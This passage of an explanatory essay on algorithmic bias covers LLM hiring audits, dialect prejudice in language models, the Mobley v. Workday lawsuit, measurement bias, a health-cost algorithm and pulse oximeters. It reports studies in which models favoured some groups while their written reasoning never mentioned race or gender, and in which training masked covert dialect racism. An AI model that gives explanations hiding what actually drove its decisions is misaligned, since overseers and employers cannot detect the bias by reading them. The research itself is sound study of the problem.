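Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, though two of those results were weak, and four showed no clear gap. The largest gap, 3.01 points, was in Llama-3.1-8B. Ten of the 12 later models with results for gender favoured women. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. The later pattern is well supported, but the only evidence for the earlier one comes from GPT-3.5-turbo.

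Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps in the same direction. They gave models real CVs from information technology, along with one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a bare prompt, interview rates hardly differed by race. When they added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 points to 11. With Meta as the employer, gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all the tests the gaps reached 12 points, and whenever they appeared they favoured Black candidates and women.

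The models' explanations did not reveal this bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. An employer who checked for bias by reading this reasoning would have found no sign of it.

Karvonen and Marks also tested a proxy for race. They removed the names and added a line saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni network of Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or of Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. Models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The gap shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race, which they had located using unrelated texts. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college, although a college can also signal other things,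 such as prestige.

### Why the audits disagree

Keita and colleagues' own audit found the opposite on gender. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert. The men's versions got higher salary estimates on average in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

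The two audits may have reached different results partly because they asked the models different questions. DeepSeek models, which appear in both audits, favoured women when choosing whom to interview but men when estimating pay. An employer who tested only the interview decision would have missed the gap in pay.

The CVs also differed in their wording. Keita and colleagues described men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic", because people often describe them that way. To separate the effects of name and wording, they swapped the descriptions between the sexes in 300 CVs and tested four of the models on them. The male-coded wording raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and role, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it in four. Where their effect was detectable, the name and pronouns accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap.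 So an audit that changes only the name can miss much of gender's effect on a decision. However, some of the wording, such as "technical lead", could reasonably count as information about the candidate's work.

Small changes to a test's set-up can also affect its results. Karvonen and Marks removed the racial gap in three leading models by asking for reasoning before the answer, then brought it back by telling the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Studies can also disagree because they make different comparisons. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named CVs with a nameless version and found that some models scored both men and women below the nameless CV, while others scored both above it. A test that compared only men with women would have missed those shifts.

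Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to the training that developers give a model after pretraining. They suggest that this training pushed models past neutrality and that newer methods are bringing them back. Results from OpenAI's models are consistent with this explanation. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black ones, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. But these are finished products that differ in many ways, and nobody in this audit tested one model before and after this training. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was causing the gap, but they ruled this out when the gap persisted after they deleted those phrases.

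None of these audits traced a gap to particular training data. GPT-3.5-turbo's results are what one would expect if the model had learned employers' prejudices from text. A preference for Black candidates is harder to explain that way and more likely came from the raters or instructions used in later training.

### Judging people by their dialect

Dialect is a less obvious cue to race than names, which developers know researchers test. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method from sociolinguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave 12 language models (versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) short texts in either African American English or standard American English, then asked about the person who had produced each text, without mentioning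 race.

Some of the texts had the same meaning in both dialects. They came from a collection of tweets in African American English that crowdworkers had translated into standard English. "I be so happy when I wake up", for example, became "I am so happy when I wake up". *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same collection, which it reports as 2,019 pairs, for a newer test. Hofmann and colleagues also used texts with different meanings, because people who write in different dialects tend to write about different things. The two sets gave similar results.

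Three of the five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with the dialect were "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were also among the five adjectives Americans most often chose for African Americans in studies from 1933 and 1951. This overlap suggests that the models learned the stereotypes from human writing, though Hofmann and colleagues did not trace them to particular documents.

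The associations also affected decisions. Across 84 occupations, the models were on average less likely to match a speaker of African American English with a job. They linked the dialect least with jobs that need a degree, such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. In hypothetical trials, the models were more likely to convict speakers of the dialect and to sentence them to death for murder. The models had to choose from fixed options based on a short piece of text, which is far from how any court works, so the results are better evidence of the association than of what a deployed system would do.

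Hofmann and colleagues found that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results. They tested this simpler explanation with other dialects, including Appalachian English, and with texts containing errors.

When the researchers asked the models directly about African Americans, the answers were much more favorable. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which developers had trained with human ratings, the strongest associations were all positive for African Americans but all negative for the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that such training hides the racism without removing it. This is likely because raters mark down insulting statements about a named group, but see no such statement when a model's answers are slightly less favorable to someone because of how they write. Raters may also have had few chances to notice the bias, since *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports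 that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training sets and that filters remove it disproportionately.

Kondapally and colleagues partly confirmed these findings on newer models. They had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and laziness. The versions in African American English generally got worse ratings, and the gap grew when a model received both versions together, as it might when ranking applicants. The gap did not grow consistently in other Llama models.

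Naming the dialect made the ratings worse still. This seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues' findings, but they named a group of people, while Kondapally and colleagues named a way of writing and asked about the tweet itself. Training may have taught models to speak well of African Americans but not of the dialect. It's debatable whether a lower score for a tweet's "sophistication" shows prejudice against its author, though a lower score for intelligence is harder to defend.

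### Mobley v. Workday

In the main American lawsuit over such software, *Mobley v. Workday*, no court has found that the tools discriminated, and nobody has publicly shown a cause in the training data. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023 and alleges that employers using its tools rejected more than 100 of his applications. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its software on information about employers' existing staff, which could reproduce old biases, as Dayton's BIN 1340 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday disputes this and denies wrongdoing. The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the case proceed on disparate impact, the theory that a seemingly neutral practice can harm one group more than others.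 The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim, based on allegations rather than proof, and more than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026, Lin also allowed a claim that the software uses "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and refuse a wider class action, arguing, among other things, that the plaintiffs' expert had declined to give an opinion on causation, as Bot Mutiny reported in *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. Workday told Fortune (2025) that it does not train its tools to use or even identify protected characteristics. That would not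 rule out proxy features, and the plaintiffs point out that Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, one of the colleges that Karvonen and Marks used as a signal of race.

### Comparison with human recruiters

A defender of hiring software might argue that a biased model only repeats what recruiters already do. Human recruiters are the right comparison for an employer deciding whether to use the software. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries, which found that ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time. An employer who replaced biased recruiters with a model that treated names equally might well discriminate less.

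Only GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model in Gao and colleagues' audit, resembles human recruiters. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to large American companies and found that Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 points, or 1.6 when they compared jobs of the same kind within each employer. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was 2.12 points. Most of the later models had gaps in the opposite direction, so they weren't copying the average recruiter. It is also unfair for White or male candidates to lose interviews because of their names.

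Even a model that copies recruiters' decisions as closely as its inputs allow can be harsher than they are. In the example with "women's", the recruiters invited 30% of the women who used the word, but the model invited none of them because it rejected everyone whose predicted chance of an invitation was below a threshold. Applicants can also try another recruiter, who may judge them differently, whereas employers who use the same model may all make the same mistake. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software. It also says that each customer decides which features to switch on and how to configure them, so they may share fewer mistakes than that number suggests.

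Comparing how a model treats different names is also a narrow test, because it can't detect discrimination by age or disability. Another review that Keita and colleagues cite found that human employers discriminated against older and disabled candidates at least as severely as against ethnic minorities. One study tested for disability discrimination by adding disability-related awards to a CV, and GPT-4 ranked the CV lower when it included them.

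## Measurement bias: when the record misses what it is meant to capture

Software can treat groups unequally even if nobody who produced its data held a stereotype. An employer that wants to find good workers has no direct record of worker quality, so it has to train a model on a substitute, such as past salary. If women at the firm earn less than men whose work is equally good, the model will rate women as worse workers, even though the payroll records are accurate.

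### Constructs and proxy measures

A construct is a quantity that people want to know but can't observe directly. A proxy measure is a recorded quantity used in its place. In *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, Jacobs (2021) gives the example of using salary, averaged over three years, as a proxy for employee quality, and points out that this would reinforce existing pay gaps by gender and race.

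Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms studied in research on unfair software arise in the step from a construct, such as socioeconomic status, to a proxy measure, such as income. Computer scientists often treat the two as the same thing. Measuring socioeconomic status by income assumes that nothing else affects it, so a wealthy artist who earns little counts as poor.

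Social scientists check their measures for reliability and validity. A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, under a system that rated teachers by their pupils' test results. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system had a similar fault. It added up the wages a claimant received in a one-month window, so two monthly payments of £1,000, on 30 March and 29 April, could count as one month's income of £2,000 and reduce their benefits.

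Validity concerns whether a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Salary is reliable, since the payroll gives the same figure every time, but that doesn't make it a valid measure of employee quality. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects. The table lists a way to check salary against each one.

| Aspect of validity | Question | Check on salary |
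|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the values look plausible? | Do experts earn more than trainees? |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Does pay also depend on bargaining or on what an earlier employer paid? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other, well-tested measures? | Do well-paid staff also do well in careful reviews of their work? |
| Discriminant | Does it follow things it shouldn't? | Does pay differ by gender among people whose work is equally good? |
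| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that went into neither the measure nor the model? | Do projects go better under well-paid staff? |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already know about the construct? | Does pay rise as people get better with practice? |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Does promotion by past pay widen the pay gap? |

The usual machine-learning test measures how well a model predicts the recorded value in new cases, so it does not detect measurement bias. A model may predict the salaries of new employees almost perfectly and still be useless for finding good workers.

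Discriminant validity matters most for measurement bias, but a correlation between a measure and group membership doesn't prove that the measure is faulty. Jacobs and Wallach note that a measure of socioeconomic status in the United States should correlate with race, because the inequality is real, and that a measure without this correlation would be suspect. Checking discriminant validity therefore requires a rough idea of the real difference between the groups, and people often disagree about that difference.

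Consequential validity is the most debatable of the seven, since a thermometer isn't wrong just because someone misuses its readings. Jacobs and Wallach follow Samuel Messick, a researcher on educational testing, in arguing that it belongs because people change their behaviour once a measure affects them. For example, teachers whose jobs depend on test results teach to the test, and the results then become a worse measure of teaching.

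Measurement bias takes four main forms: an instrument that gives wrong readings for one group, a proxy measure tied to group membership, missing records, and random errors that are larger for one group.

### An instrument that reads wrongly for one group

In the simplest case, the record is off by a fixed amount that depends on the group:

$$\text{recorded value}=\text{true value}-b_g$$

Suppose true ability follows a bell curve in two groups, A and B, each with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An employer wants people at 115 or above, which is about 15.9% of each group. If the employer's test scores everyone in group B 5 points too low, members of that group need a true ability of 120 to pass, and only 9.1% have it. Oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, can also be systematically wrong for patients with darker skin.

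In *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, Aigner and Cain (1977) regard a constant error like this as inconsequential, because an employer that knows about it can add the 5 points back. But the scores alone don't reveal the error, because an accurate test would produce the same scores if group B's ability really were 5 points lower. Aigner and Cain suggest that employers can learn workers' true ability by evaluating them on the job, but this helps only if those evaluations don't have the same error.

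Real errors are seldom constant. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more. Subtracting the average exaggeration from every man's stated height would give the right average for men, but it would understate the heights of those who had reported theirs accurately.

### A proxy measure tied to group membership

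A proxy measure can mislead even if every entry is accurate, because it depends on something besides the construct:

$$m=aq+cw$$

Here *m* is the proxy measure, *q* is the construct and *w* is some other influence that is more common in one group. A hypothetical firm pays £500 for each point of an employee's quality, plus £5,000 to anyone who negotiated when hired. If 60% of the men and 20% of the women negotiated, men earn £2,000 more on average than equally good women. A model that used pay to measure quality would rate the men 4 points higher on average.

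An auditor would find no mistakes in the payroll, and no fixed adjustment would correct the problem. Adding £2,000 to every woman's salary would overrate the women who negotiated and still underrate the others. Medical spending has the same weakness as a measure of health need.

In *What is data bias?*, Rogers and Jonker give the example of a college that relies on school grades. A more capable student may have lower grades because they took harder courses at a more demanding school. This would be measurement bias if one group attended such schools more often. Rogers and Jonker write for IBM, as Holdsworth does, but they define measurement bias partly as data whose accuracy or quality differs across groups, which is much closer to the researchers' meaning than Holdsworth's "incomplete data".

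### Missing records and selective labels

Incomplete data can cause measurement bias if more is missing for one group than for another. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes factory workers whose supervisors watch some groups more closely than others. If two teams each make 20 mistakes a month, and supervisors catch 30% of one team's mistakes and 60% of the other's, the records will show 6 and 12 mistakes. The second team will look twice as careless, which may lead supervisors to watch it even more closely. Arrests have a similar weakness as a record of crime, and credit files can miss loans that people repaid outside the banks.

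Sometimes a record is missing because of an earlier decision. A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Likewise, a court can't observe what a defendant jailed before trial would have done if released. Over 60% of Americans live in places that use risk assessment tools for pretrial decisions, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

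Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses them in a short formula:

$$Y=ZY^*$$

*Y\** is the true outcome, with 1 for repayment and 0 for default. *Z* is 1 if anyone observed that outcome and 0 if not, and *Y* is the recorded outcome. A good borrower whom the bank refused is recorded as 0, and so is someone who defaulted. The bank can't tell the two apart unless it also records *Z*.

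An audit that leaves out refused applicants can easily miss unfairness. In the earlier lending example, 60 of the 100 applicants in each group would repay, and the true positive rates were 80% in group A (48/60) and 60% in group B (36/60). An auditor who looks only at people with known outcomes will find a rate of 100% in both groups (48/48 and 36/36), because all of those people got a loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the gap in true positive rates among accepted people is always zero, however unfair the decisions were.

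The bank could instead fill in the missing outcomes. Mitchell and colleagues discuss two ways to do this and think neither is likely to be right. The bank could extrapolate from the people it approved. It also approved 8 applicants in each group who would default, so the repayment rates among approved people were 86% in group A and 82% in group B, well above the true 60%. Or it could trust its earlier decisions and assume that everyone it refused would have defaulted. Valdrighi and colleagues give a formula for the resulting error in the gap between the groups' shares of good borrowers:

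$$\text{apparent gap}=\text{true gap}+(\rho_B\,\varepsilon_B-\rho_A\,\varepsilon_A)$$

For each group, *ρ* is the share of applicants whom the bank refused, and *ε* is the average error in the outcomes it filled in for them. The bank refused 56 people in group B, 24 of whom would have repaid, so *ρε* is 0.56 × (−24/56) = −0.24. In group A it refused 44 people, 12 of whom would have repaid, so *ρε* is −0.12. The two groups' true repayment rates are equal, but group B's recorded rate is 12 percentage points lower.

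Mitchell and colleagues class selective labels as a sampling problem. That makes sense if a bank drops refused applicants from its data. If it keeps their applications but leaves the outcomes blank or invents them, the records are incomplete or wrong, and this happens more often for the group it refused at a higher rate.

Holdsworth's example of a college whose file covers only graduates shows that the same data can have either fault, depending on how it is used. If the college wants to learn what leads to graduation, the file suffers from under-representation because it contains no dropouts. The file is also a biased measure of entrants' ability if the college uses it to compare groups. Suppose two groups each have 100 entrants, half with marks of 70 and half with marks of 50. Ten of the weaker students drop out of group A and 40 drop out of group B. The graduates' average is then about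 61 in group A and 67 in group B, although the entrants' average was 60 in both groups.

### Larger random errors for one group

Random errors that average zero in both groups can still lead to unequal decisions if they are larger in one group. Phelps's 1972 model of statistical discrimination shows how. As before, suppose that true ability has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 in both groups. A test score is a person's true ability plus a random error, and the error has a standard deviation of 5 in group A and 15 in group B. An employer with no prejudice, who knows all this, makes the best possible estimate of each person's ability from the score *s*:

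$$\hat{q}=100+r(s-100),\qquad r=\frac{15^2}{15^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

Here *σ<sub>e</sub>* is the standard deviation of the error, and *r* is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability. The reliability is 225/250 = 0.9 for group A and 225/450 = 0.5 for group B. The loan officer's formula for combining an applicant's file with a group average works the same way, except that the groups' averages differed in that example and only the reliability differs here.

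If someone in group B scores 130, the employer should expect half of the 30 points above average to be luck and estimate the person's ability at 115. To reach an estimate of 115, someone in group A needs a score of only 100 + 15/0.9, or about 117. As a result, the employer selects about 14.6% of group A and 7.9% of group B, although 15.9% of each group truly qualify.

| Estimate required | Share of each group with that ability | Selected from group A | Selected from group B |
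|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 84.1% | 85.4% | 92.1% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 115 | 15.9% | 14.6% | 7.9% |
| 130 | 2.3% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

The groups receive unequal treatment even though they have the same average ability and the employer is not prejudiced against either. With the bar at 115, the employer selects about 77% of the qualified people in group A and 33% of those in group B. A person whose true ability is 120 has a 75% chance of selection in group A and a 25% chance in group B.

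This test is unbiased in the statistical sense, because its errors average zero for everyone. But the employer's estimates are too low for able people, and by more in group B. People with a true ability of 130 get an average estimate of 127 in group A and 115 in group B. Unequal noise therefore counts as measurement bias here.

With the bar at 85, group B has the advantage. Most people are above that level, so an employer who is unsure about someone is more likely to accept them. The employer accepts about 67% of the unqualified people in group B, compared with 23% of those in group A.

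Aigner and Cain argue that a test's lower reliability for group B isn't economic discrimination if employers hire everyone and pay each person according to estimated productivity. High scorers in group B earn less, and low scorers earn more, than group A members with the same scores, and the two groups' average wages are equal. But a hiring bar removes this balance because low scorers don't get hired. In their extreme example, the test is perfect for white workers and worthless for Black workers, and the bar is at the average, so employers hire half the white workers and no Black workers.

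Competition for jobs widens the gap. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, describe a model by Cornell and Welch in which employers know more about candidates from the dominant group. As the number of candidates per job grows, the chance that candidates from that group fill every job approaches 100%.

Unequal noise can also create a real difference in skill. Fang and Moro describe a 1983 model by Lundberg and Startz in which workers decide how much to invest in their own skills, and the best amount is proportional to *r*. With the reliabilities above, members of group B would invest only 56% as much as members of group A (0.5/0.9), because the test would pick up less of any improvement. Even an accurate record of the two groups' skills would then show a gap caused by the unequal noise in the test.

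The employer in Phelps's model treats people differently by group, since a score of 120 is enough in group A but not in group B. Using the same cutoff for everyone doesn't produce equal results either. If the employer takes everyone who scores 115 or more, it selects 17% of group A and 24% of group B, because more people in group B reach that score by luck. More than half of those it selects from group B are unqualified. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) show more generally that when an employer ranks people by raw score and selects fewer than half, the group with the noisier scores gets more than its share, and when it selects more than half, that group gets less than its share.

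Noise often comes from unfamiliarity. Emelianov and colleagues suggest that recruiters judge female executives less accurately because they have seen fewer of them, and Fang and Moro mention language barriers. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) extends Phelps's model to colleges that combine several sources of information, such as grades, recommendation letters and test scores. Colleges tend to be more familiar with the letter writers and courses at privileged schools. A college that knows how much its sources underrate a group on average can correct for that, but it can't recover information it never had about individuals. Dropping a test can therefore hurt the group the college already knows less about, but it can also help that group if many of its members can't apply because they can't take the test.

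The same kind of test may be noisier for one group in one setting and for another group in a different setting. Aigner and Cain cite a 1973 review which found that the SAT, an American college admissions test, predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students. But Garg and colleagues quote a 2020 University of California report which found that test scores were more predictive for under-represented groups.

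Accounts of what Phelps assumed also differ. Fang and Moro present unequal noise as the second of two cases in Phelps's work. According to Aigner and Cain, Phelps mostly assumed equal noise, along with a lower average and a wider spread of true ability among Black workers. These assumptions imply that tests were more reliable for Black workers. Aigner and Cain found this implausible and analysed the opposite case.

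### Why more of the same data does not help

More ratings of lab technicians did not help in Suresh and Guttag's example, because collecting data on more people changes who is in the dataset but not how anyone is recorded. Repeated measurements of the same person have a similar limit. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the average of many readings of a person's height approaches the true height only if the ruler itself is accurate. For an instrument that reads low by *b<sub>g</sub>*, the average of *n* readings is

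$$\bar{x}_n=\text{true value}-b_g+\bar{e}_n$$

where *ē<sub>n</sub>* is the average random error. More readings shrink *ē<sub>n</sub>* towards zero but leave *b<sub>g</sub>* as it was, so the result becomes more precise without becoming more accurate.

With enough data, random errors in a numerical label do no harm, because they cancel out as a model averages over many people. Suresh and Guttag say this of purely random noise in general, but it is not true of random errors in a feature. In Phelps's model, an extra point on the test predicts an extra half point of ability in group B, and more records only make the estimate of that half more precise.

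Testing the same people more often does help if the errors are independent. The average of nine tests then has an error with a standard deviation of 15/√9 = 5, which would make group B's scores as reliable as group A's. But if the test underrates some candidates because it is in their second language, nine tests in that language may all underrate them.

Under-representation differs from measurement bias because each record can be accurate. Suresh and Guttag give the example of data from smartphone apps, which can include too few older and poorer people because they are less likely to own smartphones. A model trained on such data has few examples from which to learn the patterns that apply to these groups, so collecting more records of the same kind from them will help.

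| Problem | More people, recorded in the same way | More measurements of the same people |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument reads wrongly for one group | No help | No help with the same instrument |
| Proxy measure tied to group membership | No help | No help with the same proxy measure |
| Missing records | No help if the same records stay missing | Help only if someone collects the missing records |
| Larger random errors in a feature for one group | No help | Help if the errors are independent |
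| Under-representation | Help if they come from the missing group | No help |

But under-representation can have the same effect as noisy records. Emelianov and colleagues note that an algorithm may have less data on one group, which makes its estimates for that group less precise. An employer that allowed for this imprecision would select too few able people from the group, as in Phelps's model, even if every record were correct. In this case, collecting more examples from the group would narrow the gap.

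## Decisions made from mismeasured data in health care and credit

Measurement bias has affected decisions about extra medical care, oxygen treatment and mortgages. In all three areas, researchers have compared the recorded data with what they were meant to measure.

| | Extra care for the chronically ill | Oxygen treatment | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity wanted | Health need | Oxygen in arterial blood | Risk of default |
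| Record used | Medical spending | Pulse oximeter reading | Credit score |
| Gap between groups | Lower spending on Black patients who are equally ill | Higher readings on darker skin at the same oxygen level | Less accurate scores for minority and low-income applicants |
| Form of measurement bias | Proxy measure tied to group membership | Instrument that reads wrongly for one group | Missing records and larger random errors |

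### Medical spending as a measure of need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital.

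The study covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black insured patients from 2013 to 2015. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider it for patients above the 55th.

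Outside researchers can seldom examine a commercial algorithm's label. Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the label and the scores, along with medical records that showed how ill each patient turned out to be. If the score *R* measured health need equally well for both groups, patients with the same score would be equally ill on average:

$$E[H\mid R,\text{Black}]=E[H\mid R,\text{White}]$$

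Here *H* is the patient's health in the year the score was meant to predict. The researchers also ran the test with costs in place of health, and found that the score roughly passed for costs but failed for health.

| Patients compared | Measure | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the median score | Cost in the following year | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| In the top 5% of scores | Cost in the following year | $35,541 | $34,059 |
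| At the 97th percentile | Active chronic conditions | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. Diagnoses depend partly on how often someone sees a doctor, but laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score.

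The cause was a difference in spending. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery in hospital and fewer specialist appointments, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Comparing average bills would have hidden this difference, because Black patients in the sample were sicker (1.9 active conditions on average against 1.2) and cost more overall ($8,442 a year against $7,540).

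To estimate the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer list. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the next two candidates for a swap were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The sample covers about 100,000 patient-years (one patient's record for one year), so roughly 3,000 were above the cutoff. By that rough calculation, the swaps would change about 860 selections at this one hospital over three years. Nobody has a comparable count for the whole country.

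The 46.5% is a demanding benchmark because the simulation used patients' actual later health, which can't be known in advance. The researchers also trained three new models on the same inputs but with different labels, and this experiment is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

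| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The three models had fairly similar accuracy by the usual measures, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could have picked any of them.

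### Is cost the right target for an insurer?

Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, but they point out that care programmes reduce only some kinds of spending. The programmes save money by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on things like primary care and help at home. Care programmes exist partly to save money, but the patients with the largest future bills may not offer an insurer the largest savings.

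Even an insurer that cares only about money should look for avoidable costs. The model trained on avoidable costs found more of them than the model trained on total costs, and 21.0% of the patients it selected were Black, compared with 14.1% for the other model. This seems to me a decisive reason to use avoidable costs for care programmes, though not for every use of the software. An insurer that wants to forecast next year's total bill should train on total costs, and the records are accurate for that purpose.

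*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* makes a related distinction between the use of care and the need for it.

*Representational Veracity* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable measure of health care use and cleared the model. That is true only if the people running the check had decided that use was what they wanted to measure. The model would have failed a check against need, such as a comparison of chronic conditions among patients with equal scores.

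Doctors had the final say on enrolment but did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the hospital had picked the patients with the worst predicted health, 29.2% of them would have been Black.

### What happened after the study

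Obermeyer and colleagues sent their results to the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, and they planned to build on this result in a future version of the product.

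The study is now a standard teaching case. Stoyanovich and Wood, for example, reprint it in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a reader for a data science course. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that the findings concern a single algorithm at one medical centre and may not apply elsewhere. That caution applies to the exact size of the gap, but the manufacturer found the same problem in national data. Using cost as the label was also common in the industry. The Society of Actuaries, for instance, compared ten widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted costs.

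*AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health* (2025) reports that the algorithm guides chronic care for over 70 million people. Most of them would never have been near the cutoff for extra care, so the number harmed must be far smaller.

### Oximeters that read too high on darker skin

A pulse oximeter shines two wavelengths of light through a fingertip. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs them in different proportions from blood that doesn't, so the device can estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. Melanin in the skin also absorbs some of the light. A laboratory can measure saturation much more accurately from arterial blood, so the oximeter's error is easier to establish than an error in measuring health need.

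*Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) found that oximeters overestimated blood oxygen by an average of 1.71 percentage points. The error was 2.60 points for Black patients and 2.47 for Asian patients. The racial gap also widened as readings fell, so subtracting the same amount from every Black patient's reading would correct some readings too little and others too much.

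An oximeter error of a few percentage points can hide a dangerously low blood oxygen level. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, cites a *New England Journal of Medicine* study of patients whose oximeters showed an oxygen saturation of 92% to 96%. True saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of the Black patients and 3.6% of the white patients.

Many studies used race as a crude proxy for skin tone. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, instead measured skin colour with a spectrophotometer. They tested five models of fingertip oximeter that England's National Health Service had supplied to covid patients at home. The 903 participants provided 11,018 pairs of measurements. All were in intensive care, where staff were already taking arterial blood samples.

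At the same true saturation, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 points higher on dark skin than on light skin. The health service had told patients at home to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. When true saturation was 92% or lower, the reading was still above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of measurements on light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% of those on dark skin, depending on the device.

A small shift can have such a large effect because many readings fall close to the threshold. It can also escape the usual accuracy test, which combines a device's average error *b* with the scatter of its errors *σ*:

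$$A_{\text{RMS}}=\sqrt{b^2+\sigma^2}$$

Suppose a pulse oximeter reads an average of 0.75 points too low on light skin and 0.75 points too high on dark skin, with a standard deviation of 2 points on both. Its root-mean-square error (*A*<sub>RMS</sub>) is 2.14 for each group, so it looks equally accurate. But if the errors follow a bell curve and a patient's true oxygen saturation is 92%, the chance of a reading above 94% is about 8% on light skin and 27% on dark skin. The current international standard for oximeters relies on *A*<sub>RMS</sub>, but Martin and colleagues found that it showed no clear pattern by skin tone in their data.

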